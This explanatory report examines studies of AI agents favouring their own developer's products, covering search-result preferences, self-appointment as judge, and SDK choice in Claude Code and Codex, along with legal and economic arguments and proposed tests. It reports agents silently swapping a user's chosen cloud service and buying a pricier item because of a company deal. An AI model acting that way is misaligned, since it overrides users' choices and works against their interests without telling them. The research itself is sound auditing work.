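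A company that writes its own tool's description can attract more calls from agents in general, including its own. A control agent from an unaffiliated company will show much of the same effect if it reads the same listings, and a tester can remove the effect by giving both tools the same description. But listings can't account for all of the tilt in VIBench, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's agentic tilt was just as large when the prompt contained no list.

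### A fix that works whatever the cause

Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model, Qwen3 14B, list the APIs that can handle the request, and then having a program pick one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, Qwen3 14B almost never listed an unsuitable API, but it missed about 11 per cent of the suitable ones.

Random choice would also remove self-preferencing between equal options, as long as the filter was neutral. A developer that used its own model as the filter could bring the bias back by filtering out rivals. The method is also less useful when options differ in price or quality, because a random pick ignores those differences. Random choice would work against any preference, so its success doesn't show whether the original bias came from familiarity, wording or ownership.

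### Scoring the sites behind search results

The marketplace APIs mostly come from small suppliers. Song and colleagues studied better-known names, using 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. Each agent ran its own web search and saw up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could select any number of them.

Different sites offer different items, so the researchers needed fair comparisons. They removed addresses and site names from the text of the results, then had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met. Two results from different sites formed a pair if they met exactly the same requirements. For example, an Amazon rug and a Walmart rug might both be round and grey but too expensive.

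The researchers then repeated each choice with the list rotated, so a list of ten results took ten runs. For every position, they compared the run that had the Amazon rug there with the run that had the Walmart rug there. If the agent selected only one of the two rugs, that rug's site won the comparison. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

A simple win rate would flatter a site that mostly appeared beside unpopular ones. To correct for this, Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates ratings from paired contests, much as chess ratings account for the strength of opponents. Each site s has a rating βₛ. When sites a and b meet, the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie are proportional to

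exp(βₐ), exp(β_b) and ν exp((βₐ + β_b)/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. With the average site's rating set at zero, the preference score is the expected difference in selection rate against that site:

τₛ = (exp(βₛ) − 1) / (exp(βₛ) + 1 + ν exp(βₛ/2)).

A site with a rating of 0.5 would score about 12 points if ν were 2. The researchers called a site preferred or dispreferred only when its rating differed significantly from zero after correcting for the large number of tests.

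The study examined the four most common sites in each type of search, which gave 144 combinations of model and site. In 110 of these, the model significantly favoured or avoided the site, with median scores of +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models mostly agreed on which sites to favour or avoid, and for ten of the twelve sites, no model significantly favoured a site that another model avoided.

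### When the site outweighs the item

Song and colleagues next paired items so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They measured how often the agent chose the worse item when it selected exactly one of the two. It did so 68 per cent of the time when the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, 2 per cent in the reverse case, and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and types of search.

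Some of the gap may reflect sensible choices. Among the 20 most common sites in the shopping searches, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. The judging model only checked whether the title and extract met the listed requirements, so a video review of a rug could count as equal to a page that sells one, even though a shopper would usually want the page that sells it. The researchers also classified the sites using the same runs in which they counted these choices, so any feature of the items that the judge missed could affect both the classification and the counts.

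The researchers tested the effect of the site's name more directly by hiding or swapping the source. On average, restoring the hidden addresses and names raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. In the swap, items gained from having a preferred address in every model and every type of search, though the gains were usually smaller outside shopping. They ranged from 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers and from 2.5 to 24 for accommodation, where three of the twelve results could have been due to chance.

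The name therefore has an effect of its own. The swap doesn't show that this effect is irrational, because an agent can tell from a web address whether the user can buy something there. Preferences between real shops may be weaker. In a later experiment by Song and colleagues, three smaller models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54 to 63 per cent of the time when the products met the same requirements.

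### How a site becomes a shortcut

That later experiment tested whether training for good choices could create a preference for a name. The researchers invented three pairs of sites with names such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The better answer was always the product that met one more requirement than the other. It came from Kelto in 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the training pairs, depending on the version of the experiment.

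Before training, the models chose each invented name about half the time. After training with the 80 per cent version, they chose the favoured name in 70 to 75 per cent of test pairs, even though both products now met the same requirements. The figure fell to between 25 and 29 per cent with the 20 per cent version and stayed close to 50 per cent with an even split. The models had learned to use the name as a shortcut for quality, although nobody had rewarded them for choosing a particular site. Training with an even split also reduced the existing preference for Amazon to between 50 and 52 per cent.

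This could happen at an AI developer by accident. Engineers might train a coding model on tasks where their own company's services tend to work best, perhaps because they know how to set those services up. The model could then learn to choose those services even when a rival's would do just as well. The experiment shows that this mechanism can work in small models, but not that it produced the preferences in any commercial model.

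### Do models favour their own company's sites?

Song and colleagues didn't test the effect of ownership, but their published scores allow a rough check. Google owns YouTube, and Meta, which develops the Llama models, owns Facebook. OpenAI owns none of the 20 most common sites in any of the three types of search. The closest substitute is GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, is a partner of OpenAI that VIBench counted as its affiliate. For each site, the table compares the average preference scores of models with a tie to it and models without one. The Facebook comparison leaves out Tulu-3-8B because it is built on a Llama model.

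| Site (owner) | Search | Models with a tie | Their score | Other models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Google) | Shopping | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −22 | −24 |
| YouTube (Google) | Accommodation | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −34 | −32 |
| YouTube (Google) | Scholarly papers | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −33 | −22 |
| Facebook (Meta) | Shopping | Three Llama models | −22 | −26 |
| Facebook (Meta) | Accommodation | Three Llama models | −31 | −44 |
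| GitHub (Microsoft) | Scholarly papers | Two GPT models | −5 | +3 |

Gemini avoided YouTube about as much as other models did, and somewhat more in searches for papers. The GPT models were slightly less favourable to GitHub than the others. The only sizeable gap in favour of a model's own company was in accommodation searches, where the Llama models' aversion to Facebook was 13 points weaker than other models'. Their aversion to YouTube was weaker by the same amount in those searches, so they probably just avoid social media pages less.

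These numbers show no sign that models favour their own company's sites. But they are a weak test, because people rarely book hotels through YouTube or Facebook. A model could avoid its company's video site and still favour the company's cloud storage.

### Replacing a service that the user had chosen

Models can also replace a service the user has already chosen with a more familiar one. Zhang and colleagues gave models existing code and asked them to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests or features, or remove unused parts. In 2.0 per cent of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service in the code with another company's without being asked. The rate was highest for debugging and translation, which often involve rewriting, and only 0.3 per cent for adding tests or features. In a separate study, 87 per cent of human participants accepted the code without directly noticing the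 change.

Models chose Google's services as replacements most often, in 14.9 per cent of cases, and replaced Microsoft's most often, in 11.5 per cent. Popularity among customers doesn't explain this well. Microsoft had 23 per cent of the cloud market, according to a report the researchers cite, but its services appeared in only 2 per cent of the code the models wrote for cloud hosting. What a model learns about a company may depend more on published examples than on sales.

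The results also hint that a model may favour its own developer. In 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service, most models used Amazon's in their code more often than the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google in eight of the 15. Llama 3.1 405B, which has no tie to Google, also favoured Google over Amazon, so Gemini's choices don't establish that it was favouring its developer. All seven models are about two years old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

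Simple instructions had mixed effects. The researchers used a smaller set of prompts, selected to include many that had led to replacements. On these prompts, the models replaced the named service about 30 per cent of the time on average. Telling them to keep the named service reduced that rate to about 10 per cent, while asking them to answer fairly and objectively was associated with an increase to about 44 per cent.

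### What a control cancels out

Familiarity is a serious objection to any test that reports only how often an agent picks its own company's product. It is a weaker objection to VIBench, which subtracts the choices of non-affiliated controls. One way to see this is to divide the probability that model m picks the first-party option into four parts:

p(m) = q + f + d(m) + l(m),

where

- q is the share the option would get on merit,
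- f is the effect of familiarity and listings that all models share,
- d(m) is the effect of extra exposure to the developer's own material during training,
- l(m) is loyalty, meaning a tendency to choose the option because the model's own company sells it.

For a control, d and l should be close to zero, so subtracting the control's rate removes q and f and leaves a tilt of d(m) + l(m). This removes the effect of shared familiarity but not the effect of a developer's own documents.

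The effect of extra exposure can be large. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million additional tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) that repeatedly described one language-detection API. The API's share rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent, with most of the increase in the first third of the training. The model had no tie to the API's supplier. If the supplier had developed the model, a tester using the original model as the control would have measured a tilt of about 12 points with no loyalty involved. The effect was still limited, as the API's share remained below the 20 per cent it would have had in an even split.

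A developer may well have more text about its own products than outsiders do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included high-quality code for its own services in Gemini's training data, which would partly explain Gemini's choices. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

The subtraction also assumes that familiarity affects every model equally, which is only approximately true. In the Qwen and Llama families, Song and colleagues found stronger site preferences in newer models than in older ones. If a well-known name added 20 points to the affiliated model's rate but only 12 to the control's, the test would show an 8-point tilt even with d and l both at zero. Such differences can't easily explain the main pattern in VIBench, though, where Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards Google and Nova Pro towards Amazon. A stronger response to the same famous names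 should push both models towards the same company.

A tilt that comes from exposure to a company's documentation is still self-preferencing, because the effect on the user is the same. But knowing the cause helps in fixing the tilt and predicting where it will appear. More balanced training data should reduce a preference that comes from exposure. A model that favours its company's products because of who makes them would also favour one launched yesterday, whereas a model that has only seen the company's older documents would be less likely to.

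### Testing loyalty with invented brands

A tester could separate familiarity from favouritism by using products that appear in no training data. The sandbox would offer two invented services, Kelto and Varnis, with the same functions, price and documentation. One would be listed as made by Google and the other as made by Amazon. The tester would give the same tasks to a Google model, an Amazon model and a control model from neither company, swapping the owners and the listing order between runs. The tester would also ask each model, separately, which company developed it.

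Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control picks the service labelled as Google's in 56 per cent of trials and the Google model picks it in 66 per cent. The control's 56 per cent already includes the general appeal of Google's name, so the tilt is the 10-point difference. With 500 independent trials per model, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points. No documents about Kelto exist, so they can't be the cause. If the gap disappeared with invented brands but remained with real ones, exposure to the real products would be the better explanation.

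A positive result would still leave one alternative explanation. The Google model may have read more favourable text about Google, and that reputation could carry over to a new product. To rule this out, the tester could invent the owners as well. The system prompt would tell the model that a fictional company called Norvane developed it, and the listings would attribute one service to Norvane and the other to a second fictional company. A preference for Norvane's service would suggest a general tendency to favour whichever company the model takes to be its own. A null result would be harder to interpret, because training could create loyalty to one real company without creating loyalty to a name in a prompt.

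Researchers with access to an open model could control how much it is exposed to a product. They would train two copies on the same number of documents about an invented API. One copy's documents would say that the model's developer makes the API, and the other's would name a rival. Both copies would know the API equally well, so a repeatable difference in how often they chose it would have to come from what they had learned about its owner.

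## The view that a company's agent may default to its own products

A company could accept either of the two explanations so far for why its agent might favour its products and still deny that the agent does anything wrong. If two options would serve the user equally well, the agent has to pick one, and on this view it may as well pick its own company's. The argument applies only to defaults, meaning what an agent does when the user has expressed no preference. It doesn't justify ignoring a clear request for another company's product.

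### Equal options and the duty of loyalty

In the Lisbon example, the traveller is no worse off with the room from the agent's own company than with the rival's. Asking the traveller to settle every tie would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. A fixed default also makes the agent predictable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives predictability as one reason for having default behaviours. But any fixed rule, including alphabetical order, would make the agent predictable, so predictability is a reason to have a default but not a reason to choose this one.

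A more serious reply comes from agency law, which governs a person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal). *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies agency law's duty of loyalty to shopping software. Under this duty, a human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit from the position. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference, the agent has broken the duty even though the principal got the widgets at the agreed price.

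Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover this problem, because the agent completed the task and did no apparent harm.

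In both examples the principal could have paid less, which isn't true of matched options. But the duty covers more than avoidable losses. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, quotes a legal definition of loyalty that rules out self-dealing and other "self-advantaging conduct without the beneficiary's consent". That definition depends on the agent's gain and the lack of consent, so a default could breach it even if the user loses nothing. Under the same definition, a company could make the default acceptable by telling users about it and letting them refuse.

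None of this binds AI agents directly today. Erickson notes that fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of doctors and lawyers to act in a client's interest, does not currently extend to conversational AI. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to software as if it were a person. They prefer to treat the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and let engineers find the means. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty by saying that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

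### Better integration, and who controls it

A company usually knows its own products better than a rival's. If it runs a hotel, its agent may be able to check live availability or change a booking without waiting for another company, and its support staff can see both the agent's records and the hotel's when something goes wrong. A developer can also test its coding agent with its own cloud services before each release.

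If users benefit from the integration, that benefit is part of the product's merit, and an agent that chooses the product for that reason is not self-preferencing. The integration argument therefore depends on the first-party option being better for users, which a tester can check by measuring whether tasks succeed more often or need less help when the agent uses it. Catal and colleagues did not record whether the code worked, so VIBench can't show whether this is true of cloud services.

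However, a company can create its products' advantage by making rival products work badly. Decarolis and Li, in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, study a company that dominates one market and sells an add-on service in a neighbouring one. It can lower the value of rival add-ons, for example by limiting how well they connect to its main product. A travel company could do something similar by giving its agent a fast booking tool for its own rooms and leaving it to fill in web forms for everyone else's. The agent would then have a good reason to choose its own company's room. A test that took the agent's tools as given would miss this favouritism, because it lies in which tools the company provided.

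### Gains and harms in the economics

Stopping self-preferencing can also backfire. Decarolis and Li examine a case from online advertising. Google supplied both the software that publishers used to manage the advertising space on their sites (an ad server) and a platform for selling that space to advertisers. In 2021 the French competition authority concluded that Google had used its ad server to favour its own selling platform. Google agreed to share auction data equally with rival platforms by 30 June 2022. Afterwards, publishers' revenue and the number of advertisers on major French sites fell markedly compared with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of similar sites used to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

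The economists attribute the loss to a remedy that changed only one side of the market, pushing publishers towards rival technology that advertisers were less willing to use. They estimate that French advertisers got roughly ten times more value from publishers on Google's technology than from publishers on a rival's. But they also estimate that a different remedy could have offset the loss by raising the relative value of rival technology to advertisers by less than 1 per cent. The French case therefore shows the risk of badly targeted rules more than it supports having no rules.

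Their model also shows how self-preferencing can benefit some customers in the short run. Suppose the company charges only sellers. If it favours its own add-on, each new seller is more likely to buy that add-on, so the company has a reason to cut the price of its main product to attract more sellers. Buyers gain if they like the company's add-on and lose if they prefer a rival's. By the same logic, a company that expects its agent to bring in hotel bookings might offer the agent for free, but might charge for it if defaults were banned.

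Two other results count against relying on the company's restraint. The company profits from favouring its own add-on even when a rival's is better, as long as the gap in quality isn't too large, so its incentives don't limit the default to ties. In an extreme long-run case, where the company takes over the whole add-on market, both buyers and sellers can suffer severe harm.

The model fits AI agents only loosely. It assumes a monopoly in the main product, but several companies sell capable agents. It also concerns a company that degrades its rivals' services, which is more severe than an agent choosing between two hotel rooms without making either worse.

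### A shop's own assistant

Someone who opens a supermarket's assistant expects it to offer that supermarket's goods, just as they would expect a shop's clerk to sell what the shop stocks. OpenAI accepted this in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. Riedl and Desai describe an example there in which a user asks about a competitor's product and the approved reply begins, "No, but I can tell you more about our similar products".

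Riedl and Desai accept that this assistant represents the seller. They object when a platform offers an agent to help the user shop and then secretly instructs it to favour certain sellers, even at higher prices. The instruction might be almost the same in both cases, but in the second the user has been led to expect a buyer's agent rather than a salesperson.

Many agents are neither clearly sellers of their company's products nor clearly neutral. A travel agency's assistant that offers the agency's own rooms beside other companies' looks like a neutral marketplace, so its users have less reason to expect it to default to the agency's rooms. The argument that users expect such a default is even weaker for coding agents, which supply most of the direct evidence. A programmer who asks for file storage wants help with code and may not think of the agent as a seller of cloud services at all.

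### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its reorganisation around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, deployers (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within whatever room remains. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

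In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gave deployers "broad latitude" because it trusted that companies with overly restrictive rules would lose out in an open market. That can only happen if users notice the rules, but OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages", which are where a deployer would write an instruction to favour its own products.

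OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and other first-party products. It also says the company intends to optimise responses for user benefit rather than revenue. The promise about system messages is one of the "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the new version. OpenAI encourages other deployers to follow the principles for first-party products but does not require it. A deployer can still explicitly tell the model to take a particular point of view, but Infobae reports that the model should not infer such a preference from what it thinks a person wants to hear.

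These promises leave gaps that matter for testing. The word "intentionally" excludes a bias that a model picks up by accident in training, which may explain VIBench's results. OpenAI also states that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so a tool list that omits rivals might not break its rules. In CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

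Anthropic addresses its own interests more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may weigh legal, financial or reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps someone. Taken literally, this rules out favouring Anthropic's products even when the options are otherwise equal. Others who deploy Claude, whom Anthropic calls operators, have more freedom. Claude should generally follow their instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

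### Choices the user never sees

A search engine that puts its own product first still shows the other results, but an agent may leave the user with nothing to compare. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora and, within an hour, has a trip that is booked and paid for. The user can judge whether the hotel is pleasant but has no list of the hotels the agent rejected.

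A spending limit prevents overspending but still lets an agent favour its own company's products within that limit. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec in which the model, before booking a business trip to London, proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The model must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. But the $450 purchase in Riedl and Desai's example was also within its limit.

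Disclosure addresses the problem more directly. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) reports that they appear separately. Users can recognise and ignore these adverts, but an agent's undisclosed default takes effect unless they object, and they don't know there is anything to object to. The agent could fix this by saying before it books, "This room is ours, and another company has an equivalent one at the same price."

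In Erickson's view, a loyal adviser must at least disclose its conflicts of interest. The suggested test is whether a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives. For example, an agent advising on small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders fund its platform. If a conflict is serious enough, the agent may have to decline to advise.

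A coding agent makes many small choices in a single task, and a programmer who sees a notice for each one will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to reserve notices for choices that involve payment or would be hard to reverse.

### Costs that build up later

The claim that the user loses nothing is based only on the moment of choice. That is usually enough for a hotel room, because the traveller can book elsewhere next time. But later code depends on the choice of storage service, and VIBench's agents mostly stayed with their first supplier in later files.

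Suppose, in an invented example, that moving a finished application to another cloud would cost €6,000 in programmers' time and that its owner plans to run it for 24 more months. Even if the two suppliers' services were equal at the start, the current supplier could charge up to €250 a month more than its rival, or €6,000 in total, before moving became worthwhile.

A rival could also raise its price once a user was locked in, so lock-in alone does not make the first-party option worse. But before lock-in, suppliers often use introductory discounts or free credits to win customers who will find it hard to leave, and a supplier whose agent brings it customers automatically has less reason to offer these incentives. The effect on rivals also grows with each tie. Over 1,000 ties, a strict default gives the rival no customers, whereas an even split would give it about 500. If the rival leaves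 the market as a result, later users have less choice, even though no user lost anything when the agent chose. A first-party default is therefore easier to defend for one-off purchases than for services that a user will build on.

### How far the Digital Markets Act reaches

European law already forbids some of these defaults, but only for companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The Act, as adopted in 2022, does not mention AI agents, but it lets the Commission designate companies for their virtual assistants, a category broad enough to include software that takes a request and gives access to other services. The Act's self-preferencing rule concerns ranking, which can include presenting a single result. An agent that suggests one hotel could therefore fall under the rule, though it is less clear whether an agent that completes a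 purchase without showing any options has "ranked" anything. The rule also applies only to the services named in a company's designation, so a large company's agent isn't covered merely because it works like a virtual assistant. An agent inside a designated search engine is more likely to be covered than a separate coding agent.

### What a test should require of a default

These arguments allow for some first-party defaults. A tester can identify the acceptable ones by checking whether the agent discloses the default and drops it when the user states a different preference or a rival option is better.

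To test disclosure, the tester finds each time the agent chose its own company's product in the action log and checks whether it had first told the user who sells the product and that a comparable one exists. A notice given after a non-refundable booking does not count. In some runs, a simulated user should respond to the notice by asking for the rival's room, so that the tester can check whether the agent books it.

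To test whether the agent follows a user's stated choice, the tester sends it pairs of requests that are identical except that one names a rival's product and the other names the company's own. If the agent complies with 90 of 100 requests for the rival's product and 99 of 100 for its own company's, the nine-point gap is a sign of favouritism. If it complied with 90 of each, it would be unreliable but even-handed. A supermarket's assistant that cannot sell a competitor's goods can pass the test by saying so plainly.

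The last check needs options that are deliberately unequal. The tester lowers the rival's price in steps and records how often the agent still takes the first-party option. A simple model of the result is

P(first-party) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·g))),

where g is the rival's price advantage in euros, a is the strength of the default when prices are equal, and b is the agent's sensitivity to price. The agent is equally likely to choose either option when g = a/b. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.3, it takes the first-party room 82 per cent of the time when prices are equal, and the rival has to be €5 cheaper to reach an even chance. A non-affiliated control shows how much of that €5 is ordinary insensitivity to small differences. The agent that paid $450 instead of $425 would fail this check at a gap of about 6 per cent, and models that recommend a sponsored flight at twice the price would fail by far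 more.

A test that uses only matched options can rank two agents in the wrong order. Another agent might always choose its own company's room in a tie but switch as soon as the rival's is €1 cheaper. With matched options, it would look worse than the agent in the formula, because it would choose the first-party room 100 per cent of the time instead of 82. But it would never cost its user as much as €1, while the agent in the formula still chooses the first-party room half the time when the rival's is €5 cheaper.

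## Whether the tilt comes from the model or the product around it

A preference for a company's own products can come from the model or from its wrapper. Catal and colleagues used a neutral runtime to keep developers' wrappers out of their results, but most programmers use a finished product that includes a wrapper. Free Systems tested two of these products for *The Quiet Bundling*, then ran one of the models without its wrapper.

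The project grew out of a class on AI. The instructor had used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies, which answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A chairman model then combines the results, and Claude Code kept making Claude the chairman. To test whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers ran three studies of Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex using GPT-5.3. They repeated every task five times under each condition.

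### Grading code by its supposed author

In the grading study, both agents assessed 25 pieces of Python code covering six subject areas and five levels of quality. The researchers attributed the code at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. They found no meaningful bias towards the agent's own company. Claude Code gave roughly equal grades to code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's. Codex graded code slightly higher when it was labelled as Codex's than when it was labelled as Claude's. Both agents preferred code labelled as human-written to code labelled as either agent's.

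Models sometimes appear to favour their own code even when nobody tells them who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2 per cent of the time on a set of short programming problems. Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's solution 63.4 per cent of the time, a difference of 11.8 points. When the solutions had a uniform surface style, the difference fell to −1.1 points, which suggests that Claude had been favouring a style, such as well-documented code, rather than its own work. Free Systems attached the labels at random, so style could not favour either company. Its result also suggests that a company's name has little effect on how these agents grade code.

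### Choosing whose model to call

The same agents showed a strong preference when they had to write code that used a language model. A program normally calls a company's model through that company's SDK (software development kit), a library of ready-made functions. Free Systems gave each agent 25 Python tasks, such as classifying or summarising text. Each task came with 80 to 150 lines of realistic code and one missing function. The existing code contained no AI libraries or access keys, so the agent had to choose an SDK without hints.

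The researchers ran each task under three conditions. In the first, the agent could use any SDK. In the second, they listed Anthropic's and OpenAI's SDKs with identical descriptions. In the third, they described the rival's SDK as faster and better documented, and cited invented benchmark figures. With two agents and five repeats, this gave 750 runs.

When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's SDK in more than 80 per cent of runs and Codex used OpenAI's in nearly all of them. When the prompt described the rival's SDK as better, Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88 per cent of the time.

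That may be close to the highest rate Claude Code could reach, because Anthropic had no equivalent to OpenAI's tool for a small share of the tasks. An agent that always used Anthropic's SDK in 22 of the 25 tasks, and never in the other three, would score 88 per cent. To compare matched options, a tester would leave out any task that only one company's service can do.

Codex's switch isn't necessarily better behaviour, because the benchmark figures were false and an agent that accepts any figures in its prompt would be easy for a seller to manipulate. A fairer test of whether an agent puts the user first would give it true information it could check, such as current prices or the results of running both SDKs on the user's data.

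### Appointing a judge

The third study tested the pattern the instructor had noticed in class. The agents designed evaluation systems for 30 high-stakes situations, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute. In half, the agent appointed one model to a position of authority, and in the other half it assigned an evaluator to each of four answers from Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. An agent that favours its own company here can bring that company business every time the finished system runs, and can also leave a model grading its own answers.

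Free Systems used four conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs:

- no list of candidates,
- a list of the four models,
- the same list with a claim that the agent's main rival had done best in a recent benchmark,
- the same list with a recommendation of Gemini.

The Gemini condition separates an agent's response to outside advice in general from its response to advice that favours its main competitor.

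Claude Code and Codex almost always chose their own company's model when they had no list of options. With a list, Codex did so less consistently, and it followed recommendations to choose another model. Claude Code chose Claude 92 per cent of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. The researchers compared these rates with a chance rate of 25 per cent, which is reasonable for a list of four models but not when the agent had no list and could name any model it knew.

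### The same model without its wrapper

The researchers then sent the same tasks to Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code. The model chose Anthropic's SDK 22 per cent of the time and used OpenAI's in most runs. When the prompt described OpenAI's SDK as better, it chose Anthropic's 16 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in Claude Code. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, it chose itself 7 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent in Claude Code.

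These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even if the five repeats of each SDK task counted as one case, leaving only 25 independent cases, a 95 per cent interval for the 72-point gap would run from about 53 to 91 points. Most of Claude Code's preference for Anthropic comes from the wrapper or something else that differs between the product and the API.

One such difference is that Claude Code lets the model work as an agent with tools and files, which it may not have had through the API. In VIBench, switching from a single response to agentic work raised the tilt by up to about 21 points, even without any company's own wrapper. An effect of that size would explain less than a third of the gap here. Running Opus 4.6 in a neutral runtime would measure the effect directly.

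Free Systems also concludes that the wrapper keeps Claude from responding to evidence against Anthropic's products, but the results support this less well. Without the wrapper, the evidence only reduced Anthropic's share from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share had little room to fall because the model already preferred OpenAI's SDK. The results show that Claude Code greatly raises Anthropic's share, but they can't show how much it changes the model's response to evidence.

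The researchers report the bare-API comparison only for Claude, so Codex's near-total preference for OpenAI could come from GPT-5.3, from Codex or from both. Familiarity with OpenAI's SDK probably explains some of it, since even Anthropic's model mostly chose that SDK when it ran without a wrapper. If all the remaining 78 per cent of the bare model's runs used OpenAI's SDK, Codex would have chosen it only about 22 percentage points more often.

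Testing a model through the API can give a very different result from testing the product. An auditor who tested only Opus 4.6 through the API would have found no preference for Anthropic, while programmers using Claude Code were getting Anthropic's SDK most of the time. If a company builds its own agent on Opus 4.6, results from Claude Code could greatly overstate its agent's preference for Anthropic.

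The numbers also apply only to the versions tested. Free Systems mentions a replication with newer models but gives no figures, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The wrapper has probably changed as well. *Claude Code Team Reduces System Prompt by 80% for New Models*, an unofficial summary, reports a large cut to Claude Code's built-in instructions. A shorter prompt wouldn't necessarily reduce the tilt, because the text responsible might be a single sentence that is still there.

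### What the reasoning trace can show

Free Systems suggests that the cause is a skill called claude-api. Claude Code gives the model a list of available skills, each with a short description of when to use it. The model reads this list even if it never opens claude-api. The description of claude-api sets out what to do once someone has chosen Anthropic's SDK, but it seems to have led the model to choose that SDK.

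The evidence is a published extract from the model's reasoning during a task that described OpenAI's SDK as better. In it, Opus 4.6 writes that the skill's description "explicitly mentions using it when building with Anthropic SDK" and then chooses Anthropic's models. The extract confirms that the model had the description in its context and connected it with the choice. It doesn't prove that the model would have chosen differently without the description, because a model's written reasoning can omit influences on its answer or justify a choice it would have made anyway.

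The same extract contains two other possible reasons. The model writes "I'm Claude", which suggests that its identity may matter. It also writes that the benchmarks "seem designed to push toward OpenAI", which was correct and could have led it to disregard the figures. Removing the whole wrapper changes the skill list and the identity cues together, so the bare-API result can't separate their effects.

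The exact wording of a skill could make a large difference. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions, possibly from another version, includes a similar skill with a broader description, under which the model should use the skill whenever the user needs a language model and hasn't chosen a platform. Every free-choice task in the SDK study fits that description. A model that chose Anthropic's SDK after reading it would be following an instruction fairly closely, whereas with the narrower wording it would be inferring a preference that isn't in the text.

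A skill can also give the agent a legitimate reason to choose its own company's product. If the claude-api skill contains up-to-date guidance on Anthropic's SDK, the agent may write more reliable code with that SDK than with OpenAI's. The wrapper would resemble the travel company that gives its agent a fast booking tool only for its own rooms. The researchers could test this by adding an equally good skill for OpenAI's SDK and measuring which SDK the agent chooses and whether its code works.

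The skill is a weaker explanation for the judge study, because Opus 4.6 did not mention the skill list by name in its reasoning when it appointed itself. Free Systems suggests that Claude Code may instead make the model tend to prefer Claude in general by making the model's identity clear.

### Telling a model who it is

Tests of older models give direct evidence that identity can have this effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word. A model with no preference would pair its own name with positive words, and its rival's with negative words, about half the time.

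On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 90 per cent of answers when the rival was Claude and 98 per cent when it was Gemini. Through the API, the rates were 51 and 53 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They suspected that the API version lacked information about its identity. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered that they were Claude 2.0.

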